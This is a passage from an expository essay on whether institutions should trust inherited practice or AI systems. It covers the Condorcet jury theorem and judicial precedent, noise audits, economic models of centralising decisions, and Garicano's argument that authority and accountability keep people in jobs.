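Burke's advice to draw on the accumulated reason of past generations has a mathematical counterpart. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that when a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer, the majority is right more often than any single member, provided that the members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. Some legal scholars treat a long line of court decisions as a vote of this kind among all the past judges.

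Take 101 judges who are each right 55% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is the sum, from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101, of

C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101 − *k*)

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of 101. The total is about 84%, so a crowd of mediocre judges makes one fairly good one.

Now suppose that only the first three judges think for themselves, and the other 98 adopt whatever most of those three decided. The law reports still contain 101 decisions, and at least 100 of them agree, which looks like overwhelming support. But the majority is right only if at least two of the first three judges were right. The chance of that is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 + 0.55³, or about 57%.

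| How the 101 judges decide | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independently, each right 55% of the time | 84% |
| 11 independently; 90 copy the majority of the 11 | 63% |
| 3 independently; 98 copy the majority of the 3 | 57% |
| All independently, each right 45% of the time | 16% |

The judges who copy are acting sensibly, since someone who is right 55% of the time on her own does better by following a majority that is right 57% of the time. But judges who follow a tradition to decide better add no information to it, so a tradition is informative only to the extent that the people who made it used their own judgment. Vermeule (2007) calls this the Burkean paradox in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*. Courts may also be slow to discover that they have been copying one another. Vermeule notes that the US Supreme Court seldom takes up a question when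 the lower courts agree on it, and litigants who know this seldom raise it. In *True and False Humility* (2020), he praised an older practice in which judges weighed the views of many courts instead of treating a single decision as binding until it was overturned.

Besides being independent, the judges must have answered the same question, and Vermeule doubts that they usually did. If a court held thirty years ago that a punishment did not offend current standards of decency, it was ruling on the standards of that time. Even when nothing outside the court has changed, the first judge asks what the rule should be, while later judges also ask how much weight to give the first judge's answer. He says old decisions still carry some information, but nobody can simply add them up.

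The last row of the table shows that when judges are slightly worse than chance, a larger group is more likely to go wrong. Shared training can similarly mislead a group of able people. Vermeule takes this point from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, who accused judges and lawyers of running the law for their own benefit. Vermeule thinks the problem remains even if every judge is sincere. If legal education leads them all to overrate the value of extra procedure, they will err in the same direction and their mistakes won't cancel out. Members of large groups may also try less hard. A post on OUPblog describes work by Kaushik Mukhopadhaya in which a jury of twelve can decide worse than a jury of six, because each juror relies on the others to pay attention.

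These conditions suggest where an organisation might find reliable knowledge in its past. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking*, a reply to the legal scholar Saul Levmore, argues that the theorem has little use where judges expect to set precedents, and more use for routine decisions that nobody will cite. By the same reasoning, ten thousand ordinary decisions in a benefits office may contain more reliable knowledge than the few well-known ones that everyone learned to follow.

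Vermeule was writing about constitutional law, and he takes no position on whether ordinary judge-made law is wise. His main objection is that Burke's contrast between one person's reason and that of many generations doesn't fit constitutional cases. When a court strikes down a statute because of precedent, it overrules a legislature with hundreds of members, who can also learn from earlier laws. Similarly, if a proposed automated system draws on the records of all twenty benefits offices, the old practice of one office draws on fewer people's thinking than its replacement does. Ferejohn (2010) thinks that writers on the subject concentrate too much on pooling information and too little on why anyone would gather it or pass it on. That caution applies to both sides of this debate, and the problem it describes was also the difficulty for Stein's loan officers.

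### Compared with what?

Perlman makes a similar complaint. In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he writes that Hartzog and Silbey never quite say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to have in mind courts that hold the powerful to account and universities devoted to free inquiry. Perlman admires these aims but says real institutions do not work like that. He also thinks predictions of utopia are as oversimplified as predictions of ruin.

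His best example is people who cannot get a lawyer. A tenant facing eviction may get worse advice from AI than from a competent lawyer, but if she can't afford the lawyer, her alternative is no help at all, and flawed advice may well be better than that. Her situation is common. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, writes that people in the United States do not pursue most of their valid legal claims because they face so many barriers. Assessing the legal system only by how carefully judges decide cases leaves out everyone who never reached a judge.

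AI help may not improve matters for such people. Arbel himself worries that cheap legal documents will bring courts more cases than they can handle, so more people will get into court but each will get worse justice. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that legal outcomes often depend on how good one side's work is relative to the other's, so the tenant gains less if her landlord also uses AI. *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a commentary from Georgetown Law, maintains that there is little evidence so far that legal technology helps people. Perlman's example supports giving the tenant a chatbot, but it is little help in deciding whether AI should replace the judge who hears her case.

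Horwitz's review in Jotwell makes the comparison harder still, because he thinks institutions were already declining. Besides the staff revolt at the *New York Times*, he mentions university administrators who wavered over protest encampments in 2024 and White House staff who published anonymous letters of protest. If he is right, the fair comparison is with what these institutions would have become without AI, which is worse than what they are today. This lowers the standard that AI has to meet, but it does not justify a technology that speeds up the decline. Refusing a technology can also destroy an institution. Horwitz recalls newspaper typesetters whose strike against computers failed to keep them out and helped put four newspapers out of business, including the *New York Herald Tribune*.

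### Like cases, different decisions

A more direct way to examine an existing arrangement is a *noise audit*, in which its officials decide identical cases separately and someone measures how far apart their decisions are. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, recommended this in *Noise* (2021). They use *noise* for unwanted variation between officials judging the same thing, and *bias* for an error that officials share.

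In a 1981 study, researchers asked 208 US federal judges to sentence defendants in sixteen imaginary cases. All the judges favored prison in only three of the cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Roughly half of this variation (measured as variance) arose because some judges were harsher overall than others. The rest arose mostly because judges disagreed about which defendants deserved longer sentences.

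Local knowledge can't explain these differences among judges, because every judge read the same descriptions. Each judge may have a trained sense of what a crime deserves, but these senses conflict, so a defendant's sentence depends heavily on which judge is sitting that day. However, a short description leaves out the defendant's manner in court and much else that judges consider, so they could disagree more or less in real cases.

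An audit of this kind also cannot show which judges were right. The relation that Kahneman and his co-authors use makes clear why this matters:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

The judges' sentences for a given case had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. If we generously assume that each case has a correct sentence and that the judges' average matches it, their bias is zero and their average squared error is 3.4², or about 11.6. A formula that treats identical cases identically has no noise, so its only error is bias. If it is two years too harsh in every case, its squared error is 4, much lower than the judges', but at four years too harsh the figure rises to 16. The formula is more accurate than the judges only if the mistake it repeats in every case is smaller than about 3.4 years.

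Noise, or disagreement among judges, makes it unwise to trust any one of them, but it is also a sign that they have not all been copying one another. That makes their average more informative, which connects noise to Condorcet's theorem. So the audit weakens the case for leaving a decision to whichever official is on duty, but it may strengthen the case for learning from what many officials have decided.

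### How strong the presumption should be

Defenders of old arrangements can answer that most of these objections don't apply to them, because they never claimed that survival proves anything. Vermeule quotes one of them, the legal scholar David Strauss, who asks only that people give past practices "the benefit of the doubt". Strauss would let judges discard a practice if they were quite confident that it was wrong. None of the counterexamples above refutes a presumption of this kind, but Strauss's formula does not settle how much evidence should overcome it.

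Hayek also allowed for more criticism than his reputation suggests. He thought people could question any inherited rule, as long as they judged it against the rest of their rules and did not try to redesign everything at once. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he accepted that legislatures sometimes needed to correct law that had grown up gradually, usually, he suggested, because one class had controlled its development. He mentioned the law between landlord and tenant and between master and servant. Hayek therefore concedes much of what North says about power. He still opposes replacing a whole system of rules on the strength of a theory, but few reformers of a benefits office would propose that.

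The defenders' most troublesome reply uses the critics' own evidence against automation. If old practices contain prejudice, a system that learns from old decisions may learn the prejudice too. Imagine that half the caseworkers in an office distrust anyone who lives in the hostel. A resident whom one of them turns away can apply again and may reach a caseworker who does not share the distrust, and an auditor who compares the two decisions will notice the discrepancy. A system that adopts the distrust would refuse every resident. The ministry would then retrain its staff and write its contracts around the system, and the path dependence David describes would make the mistake hard to undo. Automation also has an advantage here, because a ministry that finds the fault can correct it in every office at once, while persuading several hundred caseworkers to change their minds could take years.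 Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone is looking for the fault.

The opening calculation gives a test for when to defer that both sides could accept. An old practice deserves trust where useless practices would probably have died out. That kind of selection requires competing practices, stable conditions and decision-makers who are affected by the results, and it works better when the results come quickly.

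The speed of feedback has to be judged together with the stability of the environment. Manioc poisoning gives very slow feedback, but the root stays the same, so communities have had many generations to adapt. Vermeule makes the same point about law, where judge-made rules may improve steadily and still be badly out of date if society changes faster than the courts can. He suggests that Burke's view may have been plausible for England in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when conditions changed slowly. He also reports a theory that English law got worse as competition between separate court systems faded.

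A small bank that lends to local firms meets these conditions fairly well. Bad loans show up within a few years, competitors take the good customers it turns away, and the bank loses its own money. A parole board meets them badly. The public usually hears about it when a released prisoner commits another crime, but nobody finds out when the board detains someone who would have lived quietly. Long experience will therefore teach a board to avoid the errors that get it into trouble, even if it makes more of the other kind. The benefits office is in much the same position, since newspapers report fraud more readily than they report an honest claimant who gave up. Its old rules deserve more trust as protection against fraud than as a way of finding the people it owes money.

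## The case that AI makes unwritten knowledge transferable

A ministry has usually been able to keep a caseworker's unwritten knowledge only by keeping the caseworker. Some economists expect AI to end this dependence by making such knowledge transferable, or *alienable*, as they call it. If they are right, a ministry will no longer have to keep a caseworker just because nobody can state what she knows.

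### From rules to examples

A conventional computer program follows instructions that a programmer has written, so programmers cannot automate a task that nobody understands well enough to spell out. In 2014 the labour economist David Autor named this obstacle *Polanyi's paradox* and used it to help explain which jobs computers had taken over. Computers replaced many bookkeepers and filing clerks, who followed explicit procedures. The jobs of managers and cleaners mostly survived because they relied on judgment, or on skill with the eyes and hands, that no programmer could describe.

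A system that learns from examples does not need people to describe what they know. Suppose a ministry has 50,000 old benefit claims, each with the caseworker's decision. Engineers build a system that uses many adjustable numbers to predict the decision from the text of a claim. The system compares each prediction with the caseworker's decision and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the claims, its predictions may closely match the caseworkers' decisions, although nobody has given it a rule. If caseworkers nearly always approved claims that showed two large payments from the fish-processing plant, the numbers will come to reflect that, even if no one ever thought to mention it.

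This removes the programmer's obstacle, but the examples still have to contain the cues, and the office's files do not contain the claimant's voice. The office can start keeping recordings, whereas it could do little about a caseworker who was unable to explain her judgments.

Autor's view of computers has changed accordingly. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argued that by combining rules with acquired experience, AI could help more workers make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. He presented this as a possibility and said it was not a forecast.

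The knowledge in a trained system is still not explicit. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, describe it as a hybrid that machines can store and apply but people cannot read. A ministry could copy the system to all twenty of its offices overnight, but it could not write what the system had learned into the manual. It would also face the problem Hartzog and Silbey described, that staff can't question a rule they can't see. The caseworker could not show anyone her rule either, but a colleague could argue with her about it.

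Ide and Talamàs use a model of how firms organise experts to work out what this copying is worth. Each person's knowledge is a number between 0 and 1, the share of problems she can solve. She may ask an expert about a problem she can't solve, and each request takes a fraction *h* of the expert's working time. If the workers have knowledge *z*, one expert can therefore support 1/[*h*(1 − *z*)] of them.

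Suppose workers can solve half of their problems and take the rest to an expert, who can solve 90% of all problems and spends a tenth of her time on each request. She has time to support 20 workers, and together they will solve 18 out of every 20 problems. If all 21 people worked separately on one problem each, they could expect to solve only 10.9. An AI system with the same knowledge could support more than 20 workers, because a firm can run as many copies as its computing power allows.

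The results depend on whether AI may do the whole job (close to substitution) or only give advice (close to assistance). Ide and Talamàs find that total output is higher when AI can work on its own, but the gains then go mainly to the most knowledgeable people, who can use AI for routine work. Advisory AI mainly helps the least knowledgeable, because it gives them cheap help without competing for their jobs. In this model, a law that kept AI in an advisory role would reduce total output but distribute it more equally.

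But the model leaves out local knowledge. It puts all knowledge on a single scale, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. It therefore can't represent a junior caseworker who knows about the hostel when the best expert in the capital does not.

### Tradition by machine

A system can also find unwritten knowledge in sources other than old decisions. In the workshop slides *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) calls generative AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". He reasons that these models follow formulas to retrieve and combine what people have already written. Much of human culture also consists of formulas, which he thinks is fine. People get those formulas from tradition, so a machine that reproduces them is carrying on a tradition.

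A letter refusing a benefit, for example, names the decision, cites the regulation, gives the reasons in a customary order and ends with the right to appeal. New caseworkers learn to write these letters by copying old ones, and they pick up how apologetic to be and which reasons to put first without being taught either. A model trained on thousands of such letters can pick up the same habits in much the same way.

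Shalizi draws on the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence from intellect. Intelligence belongs to one person and dies with her unless she puts it into a lasting form. Intellect is "community property" that people can hand down, like the alphabet. This is close to Burke's idea of a stock of reason built up over generations, and it suggests a partial answer to Collins. A newcomer may have to join a community to learn its standards, but the community's writing also contains traces of those standards, and a model can read far more of that writing than any newcomer could.

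It is less clear how much of an institution's tradition gets into text. Amazonian families passed on the treatment of manioc by doing it in front of their children. In the benefits office, a caseworker who notices a small irregularity and lets it pass may write nothing down, so the letters on file will make the office look stricter than it is. A model also learns practices without the reasons for them, as new staff do, but new staff will be there when a practice goes wrong.

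### Two cafés and a headquarters

Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot because that person's knowledge could not reach the centre. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what would follow if AI let that knowledge reach the centre. They consider "transformative" AI, which could do all the cognitive work that people do. They expect it to make more written records usable, to learn know-how from traces of experts' work (as in a study of call-centre staff that Brynjolfsson co-wrote), and to find patterns nobody knew, as fraud-detection systems already do.

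The model has two local managers and a headquarters, like a café chain in which each manager runs one café. Whoever owns a café holds the *residual decision rights* over it, meaning the authority to decide whatever contracts and procedures did not settle in advance. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, and headquarters can make its own investments. No contract can specify these efforts and investments, so each party makes them only to the extent that it expects to share in the results.

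The parties divide the output by a rule called the Shapley value. Imagine the three arriving one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and pay each party the average of what its arrival adds. The managers cannot team up without headquarters. A manager who arrives before headquarters, as she does in three of the six orders, therefore adds only what she can produce alone. In one order she finds headquarters there without the other manager, and in the other two she arrives last and completes the group. Her reward for a little extra effort is

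½ × *alone* + ⅙ × *pair* + ⅓ × *all*

where each word stands for the output that the extra effort adds in that group: the manager alone, the manager with headquarters, or all three parties. The last term is the same whoever owns the cafés, because the three together always have both, so the comparison can ignore it.

Two numbers describe the business. The *coordination multiplier*, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when a group controls both cafés instead of one. The *local autonomy parameter*, α, runs from 0 to 1 and measures the value a manager could get from her effort at her own café without headquarters, as a share of what she and headquarters could get from it together. That joint value is set to 1.

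If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager alone has no café and produces nothing, but paired with headquarters she has the benefit of both. Her incentive is λ/6. If each manager owns her café, the pair has only one café to work with, but the manager also has something to fall back on if negotiations fail. Her incentive is 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α

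In this version, headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest if it owns the cafés. When λ exceeds 1 + 3α, central ownership makes everyone invest more. This raises total output net of costs, because all the parties tend to invest too little when each bears the full cost of its effort and keeps only part of the return.

The argument so far assumes that knowledge can move with the café, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider knowledge that cannot. In this case, a café is useless without its manager, because only she can have the necessary knowledge of the neighbourhood. If headquarters owns both cafés but works with only one manager, the other café is worthless to them. The multiplier therefore drops out, leaving an incentive of 1/6. A manager who owns her café still has her fallback.

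Take λ = 2, so that coordination doubles the value of effort, and α = 0.2, and assume that α is the same whether or not knowledge can move. The manager's incentives, without the common term, are:

| | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns her café |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable knowledge | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Non-transferable knowledge | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The ranking reverses if the only change is that knowledge can't move. Headquarters' own incentive is then the same under either arrangement, so local ownership is better however large λ is. This is a precise version of Hayek's conclusion, and it shows how much that conclusion depends on his claim that the knowledge stays where it is.

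Central ownership is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α, but it can also be better when that condition isn't met. With α = 0.4 and transferable knowledge, the manager's incentive is 0.33 under central ownership and 0.37 under local ownership, yet central ownership could still produce more overall if headquarters' extra investment were valuable enough. So an efficient takeover may leave managers with less reason to learn about their neighbourhoods, much as loan officers in Stein's model do less research when they don't control the money.

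Headquarters also has to be able to use what it receives. In an extended model with *N* managers, headquarters can handle only *K* of their cafés at once, and the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

With twenty cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only five of them needs a multiplier above 4.9. If AI lets it handle all twenty, the threshold falls to about 1.2. So even where knowledge was already easy to send, AI could favour central control by giving headquarters the capacity to read it.

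### What the model leaves open

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that AI makes local knowledge transferable and derive what would follow. They give examples to support the assumption, but the derivation is not evidence for it.

Their historical evidence has a similar gap. It suggests that a head office will take over decisions once the relevant information reaches it, but it does not show that AI can extract knowledge a shop manager could never put into words. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. Single-shop firms' share of American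 retail sales fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007, though large chains can also buy more cheaply. The chains centralized these decisions using sales data and explicit instructions, long before AI could learn much from examples.

The model is also about ownership and investment in firms, where more output is better and the parties bargain over it. A ministry already owns its benefits offices, and caseworkers can't threaten to take one with them if they leave. The model also doesn't measure whether an office's decisions are correct or fair, so a ministry might coordinate its twenty offices perfectly and still refuse benefits to people who qualify in all of them.

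Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list forces that could keep decisions local. Some knowledge may be hard to capture, especially knowledge of rare cases, because there are few examples to learn from. They give the example of radiologists, who may see a condition once in a career. In a benefits office, too, the claims that most need judgment are often unlike any on file. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig respond that AI may get better at learning from a few examples, which would limit human advantages to ever rarer cases.

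They add that even an economy run wholly by machines might keep some decisions local. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and AI agents would still meet situations that no contract covered. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want one, for example from a judge at sentencing. They also think local control may do better in turbulent periods, when someone has to react quickly. They still expect much more centralisation on balance, but admit it may not come steadily or soon.

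### Knowledge can flow outward

The economist Avi Goldfarb, who wrote a comment on the chapter, thinks the same technology could have the opposite effect. He points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that head offices have tacit knowledge too. A café franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while many of the local manager's decisions are already in the franchise manual. If AI makes the head office's knowledge transferable, an independent café owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain, and might not need the chain.

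Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can move in this direction, but reply that central ownership will still be better where coordination matters a great deal and managers can do little alone. Goldfarb, however, expects AI to increase how much managers can do alone, which the model represents as α. If AI raises α from 0.2 to 0.5, a manager's incentive under local ownership rises from 0.27 to 0.42, above the 0.33 she would have under central ownership. The multiplier would then have to exceed 2.5 to guarantee that central ownership was better.

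Coordination may not need common ownership, either. Goldfarb mentions Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, which supply payment systems, logistics and analysis to small sellers who run their own businesses. He also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. His argument depends on many people having access to powerful AI. He thinks they will, because computers and the internet spread widely and generative AI has so far spread faster. A few suppliers could prevent this by controlling the best systems, which he acknowledges by calling for competition between them.

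If knowledge flowed outward in a ministry, every benefits office might have the legal expertise that is now in the capital, so a caseworker could settle an unusual claim without referring it upwards. Autor hopes for something similar for workers outside the elite professions. Transferable knowledge therefore weakens one reason for keeping a decision where it is, but it does not determine where the decision should be made.

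### Central planning and knowledge that does not exist yet

The dispute over where decisions should be made began with whole economies. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist planner could not use resources efficiently, because without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them. Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could calculate the prices if it knew people's preferences and the available resources. Hayek objected that nobody could give the board that information. Lange later proposed that computers could calculate the prices, and AI has revived the idea.

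Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI does not make central planning workable. He accepts that it can process far more data than any planner, but argues that some of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist until somebody makes a choice, so AI cannot find it in records beforehand. In an example he borrows from the economist Lynne Kiesling, a person asked out of the blue what she would pay for a can of sparkling water may have no idea. She finds out at the airport, where a can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day.

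This objection differs from Polanyi's. The caseworker has a judgment for a system to imitate, even though she can't explain it, but the thirsty traveller hasn't made up her mind, so there is no decision to imitate.

The objection is strong against a planner who wants to calculate everything beforehand, but weaker against a system that acts. A retailer's AI could offer the water at different prices in different places and observe what people do. This would produce the knowledge in the way Kiesling describes, through real choices. Like Hartzog and Silbey, Davidson argues that AI systems draw only on the past, so he thinks they cannot discover opportunities as entrepreneurs do. He cites a 2023 finding that language models could not generalise beyond their training data, but better systems could refute this part of his argument.

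The point that survives is that a retailer can experiment because its customers are free to refuse and its competitors set their own prices. Davidson borrows the economist Murray Rothbard's argument that a firm can judge whether its departments make money only by comparing them with outside markets. A single firm that owned everything would have nothing to compare them with. So even if AI lets Walmart plan on a larger scale, that would not show that a government could plan without markets. Goldfarb likewise doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies and socialism.

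Davidson also describes how General Motors, which had built elaborate central controls, discovered during a 1924 downturn that it lacked reliable figures on how many cars it was selling. He presents this as a failure of central planning. But the company's president, Alfred Sloan, responded by making dealers report their sales and paying an outside firm for data on new registrations. The missing information was something people could collect, so the story may also show what better data can do.

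Something like the sparkling-water problem does arise in the benefits office, when a caseworker asks a confused claimant one more question and the answer clears the matter up. A ministry system that reads finished forms would never get that answer, because it didn't exist until she asked. A system that conducted the interview might get it, if the ministry let it depart from the standard questions and act on the answers. The ministry would then be giving the system some of the caseworker's residual decision rights as well as her knowledge.

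## The case that authority, more than knowledge, keeps people in place

Suppose a ministry builds a system that has learned everything a good caseworker knows. The ministry still has to decide whether the system may stop someone's payments, and who answers to the claimant when it is wrong. Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, thinks problems like these will keep people in many jobs however capable AI becomes. In a working paper and a book, *Messy Jobs*, both from 2026, he and his co-authors Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that some jobs are hard to split up, and that organisations need someone with the authority to settle disputes.

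### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Forecasts of job losses often list the tasks in an occupation and count how many AI can do. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, object that employers pay for whole jobs, and that separating a job's tasks can be costly. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do that task alone and leave the person with the other. If separating the tasks costs little, the job is a *weak bundle*, and AI takes over one task and narrows the job. In a *strong bundle*, nobody can reassign the tasks independently, so AI helps the worker do her job better without replacing her.

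Whether to split a job between a caseworker and an AI system depends on how long the hand-off takes. In an invented example, a caseworker spends an hour checking the documents for a claim and another hour interviewing the claimant and deciding. With an AI assistant, she checks the documents in half the time, so each claim takes her 1.5 hours. If the system checks the documents alone, she saves the whole hour but has to learn what it found. When this hand-off takes six minutes, a claim takes her 1.1 hours, and splitting the job is worthwhile. When it takes 48 minutes, a claim takes her 1.8 hours, and the ministry does better to leave both tasks with her and give her the assistant.

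Even splitting a job may not put anyone out of work. At 1.1 hours per claim, the office could keep all its caseworkers busy if it received 82% more claims. A tax adviser might attract that much extra business by cutting her prices, but people don't become eligible for benefits because claims are cheaper to process. Garicano and colleagues find that AI displaces workers in easily split jobs, or "weak bundles", only when lower prices raise demand too little to keep them all busy.

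In *The task is not the job*, an essay drawn from the same work, Garicano describes three things that make a bundle stronger, one of which is unpredictable demand. For example, a claimant rings about a late payment, and it emerges that her husband has died and she no longer knows what she is entitled to. Nobody could have divided that call in advance between a machine and a person. Wu spent time with a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years, where a senior manager said that switching back and forth between AI and staff would cost too much.

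Doing one task can also help a person do another better. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, describes the same effect in public offices, where an official who has to justify a decision to a resident comes to understand the case better.

Finally, it may be impossible to separate the AI's contribution from the person's. Monge imagines a policy adviser who uses AI to prepare a brief for a minister. The AI writes 80% of the words, but the adviser adds most of the value by cutting one paragraph and inserting a sentence. If the brief misleads the minister, nobody can easily divide the blame, so her department has a reason to make one person answerable for the whole brief.

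Better AI could weaken the first two of these forces. A system that handled both the late payment and the bereavement would not need to hand over the call, and one that read the whole medical record might recover much of what the radiologist learned from the patient. Garicano accepts part of this. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk he gave in July, reports that he sees unbundling as the real threat to workers, because falling coordination costs could leave them with little of their original job. He also admitted that little good research exists on which bundles will survive. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* points out that the working paper assumes some jobs are strongly bundled and works out what follows, so the paper does not settle the question.

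A messy job is not always safe from automation. In Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* (2026), an account of the same talk, Garicano gives the example of a receptionist. Visitors all want something different, but he says a kiosk may still replace the receptionist because little of the work is intellectually difficult.

### Accountants and clerks

Garicano's main example is accountancy. In a 2013 study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. By Garicano's figures, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million accountants and auditors and expects their number to grow by 5% by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falls by 6%. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which a firm can easily automate. Accountants work out how tax law applies to a particular client, sign audits that banks rely on,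 and face legal consequences if those audits are wrong.

The contrast fits the theory, but these are official projections, and nobody yet knows whether they are right. Earlier automation also fits the theory less neatly. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson showing that after computers took over routine work from accounting and inventory clerks, wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Computers had taken the simpler part of the accounting clerks' work, so those who remained in the shrinking occupation were doing a more expert job and could earn more.

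Garicano finds the same pattern among American travel agents. Their number has fallen by more than 60% since the dot-com boom, yet average earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. He infers that online booking replaced the less valuable part of their work, leaving them with the more valuable part. Some of the rise may have come simply from the worst-paid agents leaving, which would raise the average.

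### Disputes that no contract settles

Garicano thinks bundling understates his case, because organisations also have to settle conflicts between people who want different things. He relies on residual decision rights, an idea that the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore developed to explain ownership and that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig applied to their cafés.

In his example, a construction contract promises a building in March. One day the electrician and the plumber need the same wall. The contract does not cover this, and whoever waits will lose a day's work, so each insists his own job is urgent. The site manager tells the electrician to wait. She has used her authority to decide something the contract left open, rather than working out what it really meant.

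Part of what a manager needs to know is information that other people are hiding. An electrician whose job is delayed may know that he could easily spend the day wiring the garage, but if he admits it he can no longer demand compensation for the delay. He could state this in a sentence, so it isn't tacit knowledge, but he keeps it to himself because that strengthens his bargaining position. A ministry or firm therefore couldn't obtain it simply by recording more conversations. He might tell a manager who has treated him fairly for ten years and will be hiring again in the spring. Garicano cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that such trust is very hard to buy. Software might sometimes earn more of it than a manager does, if the electrician believed that his admission would never be used against him, but he would also have to trust the software's owner.

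The manager also bears the consequences if she decides badly, because her firm can dismiss her and her clients can sue. This makes her careful and gives people harmed by her decision someone to hold responsible. Garicano mentions the audio company Sonos, which replaced its chief executive after a failed product launch and moved on. Engineers might make an AI system careful without giving it anything to fear, but dismissing it would not satisfy anyone in the same way.

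And the electrician has to accept the decision. People often put up with a result they dislike if they think the process was fair and the person who decided is accountable for it. Garicano believes this is why organisations hold so many meetings. People in a department that is going to lose its budget want to be heard first, even if everyone already knows what they will say.

An AI system might know everything about the building site, including the electrician's secret, and correctly conclude that he should wait. A retired builder walking past might reach the same conclusion, and the electrician would be free to ignore him. The electrician can't ignore the manager in the same way, even when she knows little and is wrong, because her firm has given her the authority to decide. She has *standing*, a recognised right to make decisions that bind other people. The retired builder lacks standing,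 however much he knows. AI that had learned everything tacit would refute the argument from tacit knowledge, but the argument from authority could still hold.

Garicano sometimes mixes the argument from authority with the argument from knowledge. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), he grants that AI can acquire tacit knowledge, and explains the strong demand for radiologists partly by legal liability. But in career advice that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026), he says that a factory's head of engineering is hard to replace because AI does not deal meaningfully with local knowledge. The advice depends on the limits of current systems, so progress in AI could overturn it.

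The argument that authority keeps people in place also doesn't establish how many people an organisation needs. If software handled everything except disputes, one manager might hold the residual decision rights over fifty building sites.

### Could the law give a machine standing?

Garicano's own answer is "in principle, yes", but he points out that company registers, professional licensing and courts that can compel testimony took centuries to develop, and that AI has no equivalents. The company is still an encouraging precedent, because legislators and judges allowed companies to own property, sign contracts and appear in court as defendants even though they cannot be imprisoned.

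Making a system's owner liable would be quicker than creating a new kind of legal person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong advice about fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. A ministry could likewise compensate people whose payments its system wrongly stopped, and dismiss the official who approved the system.

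Insurance could spread the cost of mistakes. If a system wrongly stops one payment in a thousand, and each mistake costs £5,000 to correct, the expected cost is £5 a decision. An insurer that charged more for an unreliable system would give the ministry a reason to improve it. But because every office would share the system's faults, one bad update could stop payments in every town at once, which makes the risk much harder to insure.

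Liability and insurance provide someone to pay, but they can't make people regard a decision as legitimate. Whether people accept a machine's decision depends on what is being decided. At Wimbledon in 2025, cameras and software replaced the line judges, and most matches went ahead without trouble. In one match, staff had switched off part of the system by mistake, so nobody called a ball that landed out, and the umpire ordered the point replayed. Tennis players had largely accepted a machine's authority to make line calls, but they still needed a person to decide what to do when it failed. A defendant facing prison might reasonably ask for more human involvement than someone to step in when the machine fails.

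### What the law requires of a human decision-maker

Monge applies the framework of *Messy Jobs* to government, and one of his examples is a benefit claims processor. He judges that AI is already capable of doing this job alone, but that the law keeps a public official answerable for each decision. He calls his ranking of jobs exploratory. The law varies between countries and generally allows more automation than his example suggests.

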